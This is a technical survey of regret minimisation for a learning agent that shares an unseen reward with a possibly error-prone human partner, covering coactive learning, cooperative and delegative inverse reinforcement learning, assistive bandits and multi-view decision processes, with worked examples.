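# Regret minimisation with an unseen shared reward and an imperfect human partner

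## The problem and the ideas it rests on

Regret minimisation with an unseen shared reward is a problem on the border of machine learning and game theory. An artificial agent and a human act in the same task, and both are scored by one reward function that only the human knows. The agent has to act well while it is still learning what the reward function is. The human may also make mistakes, which makes both harder. Researchers measure the agent's success by regret, which is how much reward the pair lost compared with some standard of good play.

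In an example from *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), a human steers a cart through a grid of rooms towards a target. Every door starts shut, and the human cannot open them. A second agent can unlock doors, but it cannot steer and does not know where the target is. If it opens useful doors, the cart arrives sooner and both agents score higher, but the second agent never sees the score. In this report, the second agent is the *learner*, the human is the *partner*, and the function that scores them both is the *joint reward function*.

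The door-opener receives no reward signal, so it can't improve through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and shifts towards those that brought high rewards. It can only watch where the cart goes, and however long it practises, it can't tell whether it did well.

### States, policies and values

The usual mathematical model of a task like this for a single agent is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) writes it as five objects, $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \gamma)$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking that action in that state. If the doors stay as they are, the state is the room where the cart stands, the actions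 are the four directions, and the reward comes at the target. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the agent doesn't need to remember how it got there.

The fifth object, $\gamma$, is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. Discounting also keeps the total reward finite in a task without a fixed end. Alternatively, we can treat $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the task ends at each step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an *episode* (one run of the task from start to finish) then lasts ten steps on average.

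A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Think of a driver's habits written out in full, with one entry per junction. The *value* of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s\right]$$

The *Q-value* $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same sum with the first action fixed to $a$. For a driver at a junction, $V$ is the value of being there, given how they drive, and $Q$ is the value of turning left and then driving as usual. $V^{\star}$ and $Q^{\star}$ are the values under the best policy.

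An example from Murphy makes these concrete. An agent stands in the centre of a column of five cells, and the episode ends when it enters the top or bottom cell. Only the bottom cell gives a reward, which is 1. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the agent steps down, it needs one more step to reach the bottom, so $Q^{\star}(\text{centre}, \text{down}) = 0.9$. If it steps up, it has to come back and arrives two steps later, so $Q^{\star}(\text{centre}, \text{up}) = 0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. With $\gamma = 0$, both moves would have a value of 0 because neither gives an immediate reward. Both values would be 1 if $\gamma$ were 1, since the agent can reach the bottom after either move and the delay would not reduce the reward.

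With this notation it is possible to point at the exact spot where ordinary reinforcement learning breaks. One of its basic methods, temporal-difference learning, corrects a running estimate of the value after every step:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\left[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward the agent just received plus the estimated value of the next state, minus the agent's previous estimate. The step size $\eta$ sets how far the estimate moves. A learner that never sees $r_t$ cannot compute this error. If it uses zero in place of the reward, all its estimates shrink towards zero and give it no reason to prefer one door over another.

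### Two agents, one reward

The two-agent version adds a second set of actions, giving $(\mathcal{S}, A_1, A_2, P, r, \gamma)$. At each step the learner picks $a$ from $A_1$, the partner picks $b$ from $A_2$, and both choices together determine the next state through $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$. The two agents still share a single reward $r$, so they have no conflict of interest. The value $V_{\pi^1,\pi^2}(s)$ now depends on both the learner's policy $\pi^1$ and the partner's policy $\pi^2$.

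Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016) had already described a game of this type in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where a human and a robot receive identical payoffs but only the human observes the reward function. They pointed out that the shared payoff gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so the rules don't need to require either.

It also matters who moves first. In a *Stackelberg game*, one side commits to a policy, and the other sees it and then responds. For example, a city publishes its one-way streets, and drivers then choose their routes. In the model of Kleine Büning and colleagues, the learner moves first by announcing its policy $\pi^1$, the *commitment*, at the start of each episode. The partner sees this policy and picks its own, $\pi^2(\pi^1)$, the *response*. The two then play until the episode ends.

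This order simplifies the partner's problem a good deal. Once $\pi^1$ is fixed, the partner can average over the learner's actions and plan alone, in an ordinary one-agent MDP with the transitions

$$P_{\pi^1}(s' \mid s,b) = \sum_{a} \pi^1(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,b)$$

The learner's policy determines where the gaps are in the maze the person steers the cart through. Kleine Büning and colleagues therefore treat the learner as a designer of environments for the human to act in. They assume that the human knows the learner's whole policy before acting, which is a strong assumption because people seldom see an assistant's whole plan in advance. They name the case where the human sees only the learner's actions as a natural extension.

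### Regret

Suppose a commuter tries out various routes over a year. The regret is the total time lost compared with taking the best single route every day. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, defines it in this way, as the total cost of the decisions actually made minus the total cost of the best fixed decision in hindsight. His definition is meant for harsh conditions: the costs have to stay within bounds, but an adversary may choose them. For a task that comes in episodes, Chi and colleagues take the optimal value, subtract the value of the policy the agent played, and add up these shortfalls over all episodes. The general pattern is

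$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\text{benchmark} - \text{value earned in round } t\right)$$

where the *benchmark* is the performance that serves as the standard.

An agent that has to learn will lose something early on, so the aim is to keep the total loss from growing too fast. If the total after $T$ rounds is $\sqrt{T}$, the agent has lost 10 units after 100 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and 100 units after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. An agent that never improves and loses 0.1 in every round has also lost 10 units after 100 rounds, but after 10,000 it has lost 1,000. A total that grows more slowly than any fixed positive multiple of $T$ is called *sublinear*, written $o(T)$, and its average per round goes to zero. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard name for this property, *no-regret*. The name is slightly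 misleading, since the total regret of a no-regret algorithm may keep growing forever.

Regret typically grows with the square root of the number of episodes, and often no algorithm can do better. For a task with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, Chi and colleagues report that no algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ over $K$ episodes, once $K$ is large enough. They also report that a known algorithm achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. At this rate, halving the average regret per episode takes four times as many episodes.

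That result applies to an agent that sees its rewards. A learner that does not see them cannot compute its own regret, because that requires knowing the reward function. In this field, researchers therefore analyse regret in proofs or simulations, and the learner has to keep it low without observing it. Choosing a benchmark is also harder, because a partner who errs may make the best joint play unattainable whatever the learner does; the 2022 model offers one choice.

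### Reading a goal from behaviour

The learner can still observe the partner's behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, a problem that Stuart Russell posed in 1998, starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would account for it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward. For example, if the cart passes three open doors and goes through the fourth, the target is probably beyond the fourth.

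The inference needs a model of how people get from what they want to what they do. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes inverse reinforcement learning algorithms as inverting such a model. With the wrong model, the same actions lead to the wrong reward. Even with the right model, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward that is equal everywhere explains any behaviour, because no action by the partner could be a mistake.

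In the textbook version of the problem, the observer watches an expert in one fixed environment. Here, the door-opener's own choices affect what it sees. A cart going north is informative about the target if the door-opener has opened all four doors, but reveals very little if only the north door is open.

### Optimal, ε-greedy and Boltzmann-rational partners

Three behavioural models recur in this literature. Here $Q^{\star}_{\pi^1}(s,b)$ denotes the value of the partner's action $b$ in state $s$, given the learner's commitment $\pi^1$ and assuming the partner plays perfectly afterwards.

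An *optimal* partner always picks an action with the highest $Q^{\star}_{\pi^1}(s,b)$.

An *ε-greedy* partner does the same with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and with probability $\varepsilon$ picks among all its actions at random. The random pick can be the best action, so with two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the partner chooses correctly 85% of the time.

A *Boltzmann-rational* partner chooses better actions more often, by an exponential rule:

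$$\pi^2(b \mid s,\pi^1) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\,Q^{\star}_{\pi^1}(s,b)\right)}{\sum_{b'} \exp\left(\beta\,Q^{\star}_{\pi^1}(s,b')\right)}$$

The *inverse temperature* $\beta$ measures how reliably the partner picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is uniformly random, and it becomes optimal as $\beta$ goes to infinity. For example, suppose the partner is in the centre of the five-cell column, where down is worth 0.9 and up 0.729. At $\beta = 10$, the partner steps down with probability $1/(1+e^{-10 \times 0.171})$, or about 85%. At $\beta = 1$, the probability is only 54%.

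In the centre cell, the ε-greedy partner with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and the Boltzmann-rational partner with $\beta = 10$ behave the same. One cell higher, a step up ends the episode with no reward, and a step down is worth 0.81. The ε-greedy partner still makes the wrong move there 15% of the time, while the Boltzmann-rational partner does so about 3 times in 10,000, because it errs less often when an error loses more reward. That seems closer to how people behave, at least when they can see what is at stake.

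*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a theoretical argument for the Boltzmann rule as well. If all we know about a person is that their choices are, on average, within some margin of the best, then the Boltzmann distribution is the probability distribution that fits this fact and assumes nothing else. Each margin corresponds to exactly one $\beta$.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still calls the rule the standard model of human decision-making, but objects to using one fixed $\beta$ for everything a person does and lets it vary with how reliable each judgement is likely to be. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that inferring people's preferences accurately requires richer models of their limits. The rule treats errors as noise around the right answer, whereas someone who misremembers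 where the target is will steer to the same wrong room every time. The rule is also not in itself a model of learning, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues note, so with a fixed $\beta$ and fixed values it describes a partner who never improves with practice.

Even if the Boltzmann rule is exactly right, research on this problem has to deal with two difficulties: the learner has to infer the goal from the partner's actions, and some of those actions may be mistakes. In the five-cell example, a learner that does not know which end holds the reward might see its partner, with $\beta = 10$, step up from the centre. That step has probability 85% if the reward is at the top and 15% if it is at the bottom, so a learner that began with even odds should now put 85% on the top. A learner that assumes its partner is optimal will put 100% on the top. In 15 cases out of 100, it will rule out the true target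 for good and go on to open the wrong doors with full confidence.

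## 2012 to 2019: first guarantees for a learner that never sees the reward

Before the 2022 model, researchers had proved guarantees for learners that never see a reward. Four formulations from 2012 to 2019 are most relevant here. In the first, the human improves on the learner's proposals. In the other three, the human demonstrates the task, takes over when asked, or makes requests that the learner may overrule.

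### Coactive learning: a user who improves on each proposal

A search engine records what people click, but not how useful the results were to them. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) formalises this as a learning problem. In each round $t$, the learner receives a context $x_t$, such as a query, and presents an object $y_t$, such as a ranking of web pages. The user returns an object $\bar{y}_t$ that should be somewhat better. For example, if the engine shows A, B, C, D and the user clicks on B and D, the engine can treat B, D, A, C as the correction. The user's utility $U(x_t, y_t)$ corresponds to the joint reward function, and the learner never observes its value.

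The benchmark is the best possible object $y_t^*$ in every round, so the average regret is

$$\text{REG}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(U(x_t,y_t^*) - U(x_t,y_t)\right)$$

The user doesn't have to find $y_t^*$. Feedback is *α-informative* if it closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the proposal and the best object, apart from a slack term $\xi_t \geq 0$ for the rounds in which the user falls short:

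$$U(x_t,\bar{y}_t) - U(x_t,y_t) \;\geq\; \alpha\left(U(x_t,y_t^*) - U(x_t,y_t)\right) - \xi_t$$

Any user behaviour satisfies this inequality if the slack is large enough. The slack measures the user's errors, which then appear in the regret bound. The journal version, *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015), replaces the inequality with an equality and allows negative slack, so that an unusually good correction can offset a bad one.

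Their basic algorithm, the *preference perceptron*, describes each object by a vector of features $\phi(x,y)$ and assumes that utility is a weighted sum of them, $U = w_*\cdot\phi(x,y)$, with weights $w_*$ that the learner doesn't know. The learner starts with weights of zero, presents the object that scores highest under its current weights $w_t$, and after each correction makes the update

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t,\bar{y}_t) - \phi(x_t,y_t)$$

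Suppose a service recommends one of three films every evening and scores each on humour and suspense. Film A is (3, 0), film B is (0, 2) and film C is (2, 2). The user's true weights are (1, 2), so A is worth 3, B is worth 4 and C is worth 6.

| Round | Learner's weights | Scores of A, B, C | Shown | Regret | User returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | A | 3 | B |
| 2 | (−3, 2) | −9, 4, −2 | B | 2 | C |
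| 3 | (−1, 2) | −3, 4, 2 | B | 2 | C |
| 4 | (1, 2) | 3, 4, 6 | C | 0 | C |

In round 1 the user asks for B, which closes a third of the gap to C, so this feedback is α-informative with $\alpha = 1/3$ and no slack. It also leaves the learner with a weight of −3 on humour, even though this user likes humour. The next two corrections repair this error.

The regret bound follows from two facts about the weights. The first is that they can't grow quickly. The learner chose $y_t$ because it scored highest under $w_t$, so the vector it adds never points in the direction of $w_t$. If no feature vector is longer than $R$, the added vector is at most $2R$ long, and therefore $\|w_{T+1}\|^2 \leq 4R^2T$. The second fact is that the product of the learner's weights with the true weights is the sum of all the improvements the user has made:

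$$w_*\cdot w_{T+1} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(U(x_t,\bar{y}_t) - U(x_t,y_t)\right) \;\leq\; \|w_*\|\,\|w_{T+1}\| \;\leq\; 2R\,\|w_*\|\sqrt{T}$$

So the user's improvements can add up to no more than a multiple of $\sqrt{T}$. Each improvement is at least $\alpha$ times that round's regret, minus the slack. Putting this in and dividing by $\alpha T$ gives

$$\text{REG}_T \;\leq\; \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t + \frac{2R\,\|w_*\|}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

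The learner doesn't need to know $\alpha$, which appears only in the analysis. Shivaswamy and Joachims also showed that no algorithm can improve on the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate in general, even if the user returns the best object every time.

The bound is loose in small problems. In the film example it allows an average regret of about 20 after four rounds, while the worst film has a regret of only 3 and the actual average was 1.75. It drops below 3 only after 180 rounds. The bound does show how user errors affect regret. If the user had misclicked in round 2 and returned A, utility would have fallen by 1, where $\alpha = 1/3$ requires a gain of 2/3. The slack would be 5/3, and the bound on total regret would rise by $\xi/\alpha = 5$. The effect of one such error on the average shrinks toward zero over time, but if the user makes one every evening, the average slack stays constant and the bound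 no longer guarantees that average regret goes to zero. Bounds in later work on imperfect partners also grow with the human's total error.

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether real users give corrections of this kind, using records of 16 undergraduates who had each answered ten questions with Google. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the ranking. According to five assessors' relevance judgements, the new ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%, and most of the others were unchanged. The corrections were still reliable for students who had unknowingly received Google's top ten in reverse order. This is decent evidence that corrections based on clicks tend to improve the ranking, though it doesn't fix a value of $\alpha$. In simulations on a Yahoo web-search dataset, regret approached zero when the feedback fitted the linear model, and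 levelled off above zero when it came from human relevance ratings that no linear model fits exactly.

Coactive learning has no states, so a bad ranking doesn't change the next query. With the cart, however, the learner affects where the cart can go next when it leaves a door shut.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: a human who can teach

The 2016 game, from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, does have states, and its human can plan for how their actions affect the learner. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, such as the position of the target. Both players know the distribution from which $\theta$ is drawn, but only the human sees its value. At every step both players see the state and each other's actions, and the learner may use the whole history of both. The aim is to find the pair of policies with the highest expected reward,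 averaged over the possible values of $\theta$.

When two agents with different information have to act together, general methods for computing an optimal pair of policies take time that is doubly exponential in the size of the problem. Here, the problem can be reduced to one with a single agent by imagining a coordinator who sees only what both players see. Before each step, the coordinator gives the learner an action and gives the human a rule such as "if the target is here, go north; if it is there, go east". The human applies the rule to $\theta$, which only they know. The coordinator is then a single agent acting under uncertainty in a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), with one hidden state for each combination of world state and $\theta$. The coordinator needs to remember only one thing about $\theta$, the learner's belief, which is the probability it gives to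 each value. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and that belief.

The number of rules is still a problem, because with ten possible targets and four directions there are $4^{10}$, about a million, to consider at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. Their method also relaxes the assumption that the human is rational.

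In this game, the pair can get more reward if the human teaches the learner, as a small example from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows. A human makes two office items while the learner watches. The learner then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and at first the learner considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. A human who acts as if alone makes two staples, worth 1.02. The learner concludes that $\theta$ is below 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the learner infers that $\theta$ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The pair loses 0.02 on the human's items but gains 4.1 on the learner's. In optimal play, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or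 roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

The experiment tested the same idea on a grid. For the first half, a simulated human steered a robot. The robot then started from a random cell and had to collect reward alone, using a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. One version of the human, an expert, collected as much reward as possible, as it would if acting alone. The other, a teacher, gave up some reward to make its path more typical of the true reward function. In one illustrated run, the expert went straight to the best cell and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that cell's location. The teacher visited both areas of high reward.

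Regret here is measured against the value the robot would have earned if it had known $\theta$. Over 500 random reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot had lower regret with the teaching human. The test statistics are strong evidence of a difference, with $F$ above 962 and $p$ below 0.0001 for regret and for two measures of how accurate the estimate was. The paper plots the average regrets as bars without printing their values, so the size of the gain has to be read from the chart. Since the humans were simulated, the result shows how people ought to demonstrate rather than how they actually do.

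Another test varied how optimal the robot expected the human to be, a setting that works like the inverse temperature $\beta$. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfect behaviour, many reward functions predict the same path, so the human cannot signal which one is true.

This guarantees a good plan for two players who both follow it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming the human's half is infeasible in practice. They also give no bound on the learner's loss if the human follows a different policy, so the result is not yet a no-regret guarantee.

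### Delegative inverse reinforcement learning: an advisor who can take over

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example of a mistake that can't be undone. One action gives a reward of 1 each time, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever, which Kosoy calls a *trap*. If a second possible environment has the two actions swapped, no algorithm can do well in both, because it can only find out which environment it is in by risking the trap. Most regret bounds avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the task restarts after each episode.

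Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a post on the Alignment Forum, uses a human advisor to deal with both traps and the missing reward. The learner knows neither the environment nor the reward function, but the advisor knows both. In each round, the learner either acts itself or delegates to the advisor and observes the advisor's action.

The advisor may err, within limits. Let $V(h)$ and $Q(h,a)$ be the optimal values $V^{\star}$ and $Q^{\star}$ after history $h$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The advisor's policy $\sigma$ has to satisfy

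$$\sigma(a \mid h) \;\leq\; \exp\left(-\beta\left[V(h) - Q(h,a)\right]\right)\,\max_b \sigma(b \mid h)$$

The probability that the advisor takes an action, relative to that of its favourite action, must fall exponentially with the value the action loses. A Boltzmann-rational partner meets this condition exactly. The parameter $\beta$ must also grow faster than $t^{2/3}$, where $t$ is roughly the number of rounds before discounting makes the rest negligible.

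The condition allows small mistakes often but fatal ones almost never, as an example from the discussion below the post shows. Action 0 leads to a trap, action 1 gives no reward and action 2 gives a reward of 1. With $t = 1000$ and, for illustration, $\beta = 100$, choosing action 1 once loses about a thousandth of the total value, so the advisor can choose it almost as often as action 2, about 47% of the time against 53%. Action 0 loses everything, so its probability has to be below $e^{-100}$. The condition also requires the advisor's most likely action to be optimal in every situation, which excludes someone with a fixed false belief about where the target is.

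The learner begins with a list of hypotheses, each specifying an environment, a reward function and an advisor. It acts alone if some action has an expected loss below $\beta^{-1}t^{-1/3}$ under its current beliefs, and delegates otherwise. When no action looks safe enough, the remaining hypotheses must disagree about which action is good, so the advisor's choice gives information about which hypothesis is true. Each delegation provides at least on the order of $t^{-2/3}$ of information, and the learner has only a fixed amount of uncertainty to remove, so it delegates at most on the order of $t^{2/3}$ times. It loses about $\beta^{-1}$ per delegation because the advisor is imperfect, for a total of $\beta^{-1}t^{2/3}$. It acts alone in roughly $t$ rounds and loses up to $\beta^{-1}t^{-1/3}$ in each, which gives the same total. Both totals go to zero if $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$,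 which is the reason for the condition on $\beta$.

If the list of hypotheses includes the true environment and reward, the learner's shortfall below the best policy for them goes to zero as $t$ grows. In the three-action example, the advisor alone is only guaranteed about half of the available value, whereas the learner gets nearly all of it. However, the constants are large. With three actions and six hypotheses, the proof's upper bound on delegations is about $320\,t^{2/3}$, which is fewer than one per round only if $t$ exceeds 30 million.

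One reader objected that an advisor with any chance of entering a trap will eventually enter it, after which regret grows linearly. Kosoy replied that the guarantee concerns a family of policies, one for each horizon $t$, and that the advisor has to be more careful over longer horizons. The total risk of falling into a trap then goes to zero. The objection still holds for a single advisor with fixed habits and an unlimited horizon.

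The post also allows for an advisor who becomes "corrupt", for instance because someone manipulates or replaces them, if the advisor avoids corruption as if it led to the worst possible outcome. Kosoy called that assumption unrealistically strong. A later post, *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, replaced the definition but kept the condition on $\beta$.

A few months later, Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, compared this result with one for a learner that does see its reward. The second result has slightly worse regret, of order $n^{3/4}$ over $n$ rounds instead of $n^{2/3}$, but it requires much less of the advisor, who only has to avoid traps and sometimes choose a nearly optimal action. Kosoy points out that in a task without traps, even an advisor who acts at random meets this condition. A learner that could not see the reward would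 learn nothing from such an advisor, so it needs the first result's stricter condition, or something like it, to make the advisor's choices informative.

### The assistive bandit: a human who is still learning

The advisor and the human teacher both know the reward from the start, but someone arranging a new desk may not know what they like until they have tried it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how to help such a person in a *multi-armed bandit*, a row of slot machines ("arms") with unknown average payouts. In each round the human asks for an arm, and the learner, here a robot, pulls that arm or another one. The human sees the robot's pull and the payout, while the robot sees only the requests and its own pulls. The benchmark is pulling the best arm every time.

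A robot can easily help a human who knows the best arm but often requests another by mistake. It pulls whichever arm the human has requested most. Suppose two arms' average payouts differ by 0.5 and the human requests the better one 70% of the time. Chan and colleagues' bound then limits the expected total regret to about 6, however long the game lasts. Without the robot, the human would lose that much every 40 rounds on average.

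The same robot can fail with someone who is still learning, because a learner's errors, unlike random slips, lead to more errors. Suppose a familiar arm gives an average reward of 0.5, and a new arm gives 1 four times out of five and 0 otherwise. In one run in five, the new arm gives 0 on its first pull. A greedy person, who always asks for the arm with the best record so far, then goes back to the familiar one. The robot counts more and more requests for that arm, and the pair can stay with it permanently, losing an average of 0.3 per round.

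To prevent this, the robot has to explore on the human's behalf. Chan and colleagues proved that average regret can go to zero if the human is always most likely to request the arm with the best record so far. The robot keeps pulling every arm on a fixed schedule, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise pulls the arm the human has requested most often. The human learns what each arm is worth from the scheduled pulls, and relying on request counts filters out the human's occasional mistakes.

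A pair whose average regret falls to zero in the long run may still improve slowly, and a person who does badly alone may be the better teammate for improving quickly. Suppose every pull gives a reward of 0 or 1, and the human follows *win-stay-lose-shift*, asking for the same arm again after a 1 and for a random other arm after a 0. Alone, they never settle on the best arm, and their regret grows linearly. But the robot can work out the last reward from each request, because the human asks for the arm it just pulled only if the reward was 1. The robot can then run the best known bandit strategy as if it saw the rewards itself, and the pair achieves the lowest regret that any human-robot pair can achieve in this bandit.

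A person who learns well alone may reveal much less. *Thompson sampling*, for example, is a good strategy that picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the evidence so far. Because the choice is random, a single request gives little information about what the person has seen. Chan and colleagues showed that if the robot is to choose the wrong one of $N$ arms with probability at most $f$, the human's requests must carry at least $(1-f)\log_2 N - 1$ bits of information about which arm is best. For four arms and a 10% error rate, the minimum is 0.8 bits.

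The simulations used four arms and 50 rounds, with a separate robot trained for each of several simulated humans. For each human, the table gives the change in total reward compared with the human playing alone, first with the robot trained for that human and then with one trained for a human who knows the best arm but sometimes picks another.

| Simulated human | Robot trained for this human | Robot that assumes the human knows the best arm |
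|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy (best record so far, with random slips) | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (a noisy preference for promising, little-tried arms) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (near-optimal alone) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the right robot, the win-stay-lose-shift human had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. The loss for the Gittins human comes from imperfect training, since a robot can always copy the human. Across 12 variants of the human strategies, assisted regret was lower when early requests carried more information about the best arm (correlation −0.82).

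The advantage of win-stay-lose-shift depends on the robot's ability to overrule requests. When Chan and colleagues let the human's choices take effect, the strategy became less attractive because each signal now required pulling an arm that might be bad. *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018) reversed the roles, so the agent suggested arms and the human decided. In that setting too, optimising the team's performance differed from optimising learning performance.

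The robot also has to know how the human learns. Training it on the wrong model often made results worse, although the robot trained for the ε-greedy human improved the results of all four strategies that fall short of the Gittins index. All the humans in these tests were simple programs, which Chan and colleagues call a significant limitation. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) moved towards more complex human behaviour by making the variance of each arm directly observable. The bandit, like coactive learning, has no states. Algorithms for repeated games in which the human and the assistant both learn followed only in 2026.

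## 2017 to 2019: cooperating with an imperfect partner when the reward is known

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers also studied the opposite case, in which the learner knows the reward function but can't rely on the partner to act well. In one model, the human has false beliefs about how the world works. In another, the human's behaviour keeps changing in ways the learner can't predict.

### A human with a wrong model of the world

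*Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) uses semi-autonomous driving as its main example. The car drives itself, but the human can override it and may do so for bad reasons, such as an exaggerated fear of accidents. The human and the artificial agent, called the helper, have the same reward function, but the helper plans with the true transition probabilities $P$ and the human plans with different ones, $\hat{P}$. The helper knows the reward function, $P$ and $\hat{P}$. It commits to a policy first, and the human responds with the policy that would be best if $\hat{P}$ were correct, so the human's mistakes are consistent rather than random.

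Suppose the car can take one of three lanes, and an accident gives a reward of 0. The human believes accidents are 25 times as likely as they really are. Overriding the car reduces the reward by 1.

| Lane | Reward on arrival | True accident risk | True value | Value the human expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6.5 | 0% | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Middle | 8 | 1% | 7.92 | 6 |
| Fast | 10 | 2% | 9.8 | 5 |

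A naive helper, which assumes that the human shares its beliefs, commits to the fast lane. The human expects 5 from that lane and 5.5 from overriding and moving to the slow one, so they override, and the pair gets 5.5. If the helper commits to the middle lane instead, the human expects 6 and doesn't override, and the true value is 7.92. If the human has to decide before seeing which lane the car takes, the helper can do even better by randomising. When it picks the fast lane slightly less than half the time and the middle lane otherwise, the human expects just over 5.5 and doesn't override, and the true value is almost 8.86.

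The *joint optimum*, the value if both agents played the best pair of policies, is 9.8. The *best-commitment value*, the most the helper can get given how this human responds, is about 8.86. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that the best-commitment value lies between the naive helper's value and the joint optimum, and can equal either.

In this example, the naive helper does worse than the human would alone, since the human would take the slow lane and get 6.5 without incurring the penalty for an override. The naive helper also did worse than a human in full control in simulations of a highway and of a grid where the agents gather food and maintain a shelter, when the penalty for overriding was small. A helper that knew the human's beliefs did considerably better than both, and randomising improved the results slightly further. As the penalty rose, the human intervened less and the results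 approached the joint optimum. In the lane example, this happens when the penalty exceeds 1.5, because the human then accepts even the fast lane.

### Influence and the cost of a false belief

How much a false belief can cost depends on how far the human's actions affect what happens next. Dimitrakakis and colleagues measure this with *influence*, the largest change in next-state probabilities that an agent can cause by switching actions. For the human in state $s$, it is

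$$I_2(s) = \max_{a}\,\max_{b,\,b'} \sum_{s'} \left|P(s' \mid s,a,b) - P(s' \mid s,a,b')\right|$$

where $a$ is the helper's action and $b$ and $b'$ are two actions of the human. An influence of 0 means that the choice has no effect on the next state, and 2 is the maximum. The definition for the helper is the same with the roles swapped. If unlocking a door always works and is the only way for the cart to get through, the door-opener's influence there is 2. If the lock jams nine times out of ten, unlocking raises the chance of getting through from 0 to 0.1 and lowers the chance of staying put from 1 to 0.9, so the influence is 0.2. Someone who believes that the lock never works would calculate an influence of 0 from their own model.

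Let $\bar{\pi}^2$ be the human's half of the best pair of policies and $\hat{\pi}^2$ the human's actual response to the naive helper. With rewards between 0 and 1, the naive helper's loss compared with the joint optimum is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_s\; I_2(s)\sum_b\left|\hat{\pi}^2(b \mid s) - \bar{\pi}^2(b \mid s)\right|$$

A false belief therefore causes no loss if it doesn't change what the human does, or if the changed actions don't affect the next state. The best commitment is at least as good as the naive one, so the same bound applies to it.

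However, the bound is very loose. The simulations used $\gamma = 0.95, which makes the leading factor 380, while the total discounted reward can't exceed 20. If the human is certain to take a wrong action in some state, the bound is at least 760 times their influence there, so it is informative only if that influence is below about 0.026, meaning the human's choice shifts at most 1.3 percentage points of probability between next states. A conference reviewer of *Multi-View Decision Processes* complained that the paper gave no intuition for how tight these measures are.

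A second theorem gives a lower bound on what the helper gains by knowing $\hat{P}$. The helper starts from the naive policy and shifts towards the best reply to what the human actually does, stopping before the human would change their response. It can shift further if the human thinks the shift matters little. The bound contains the same large factor, so it can be negative, and then it doesn't guarantee any gain.

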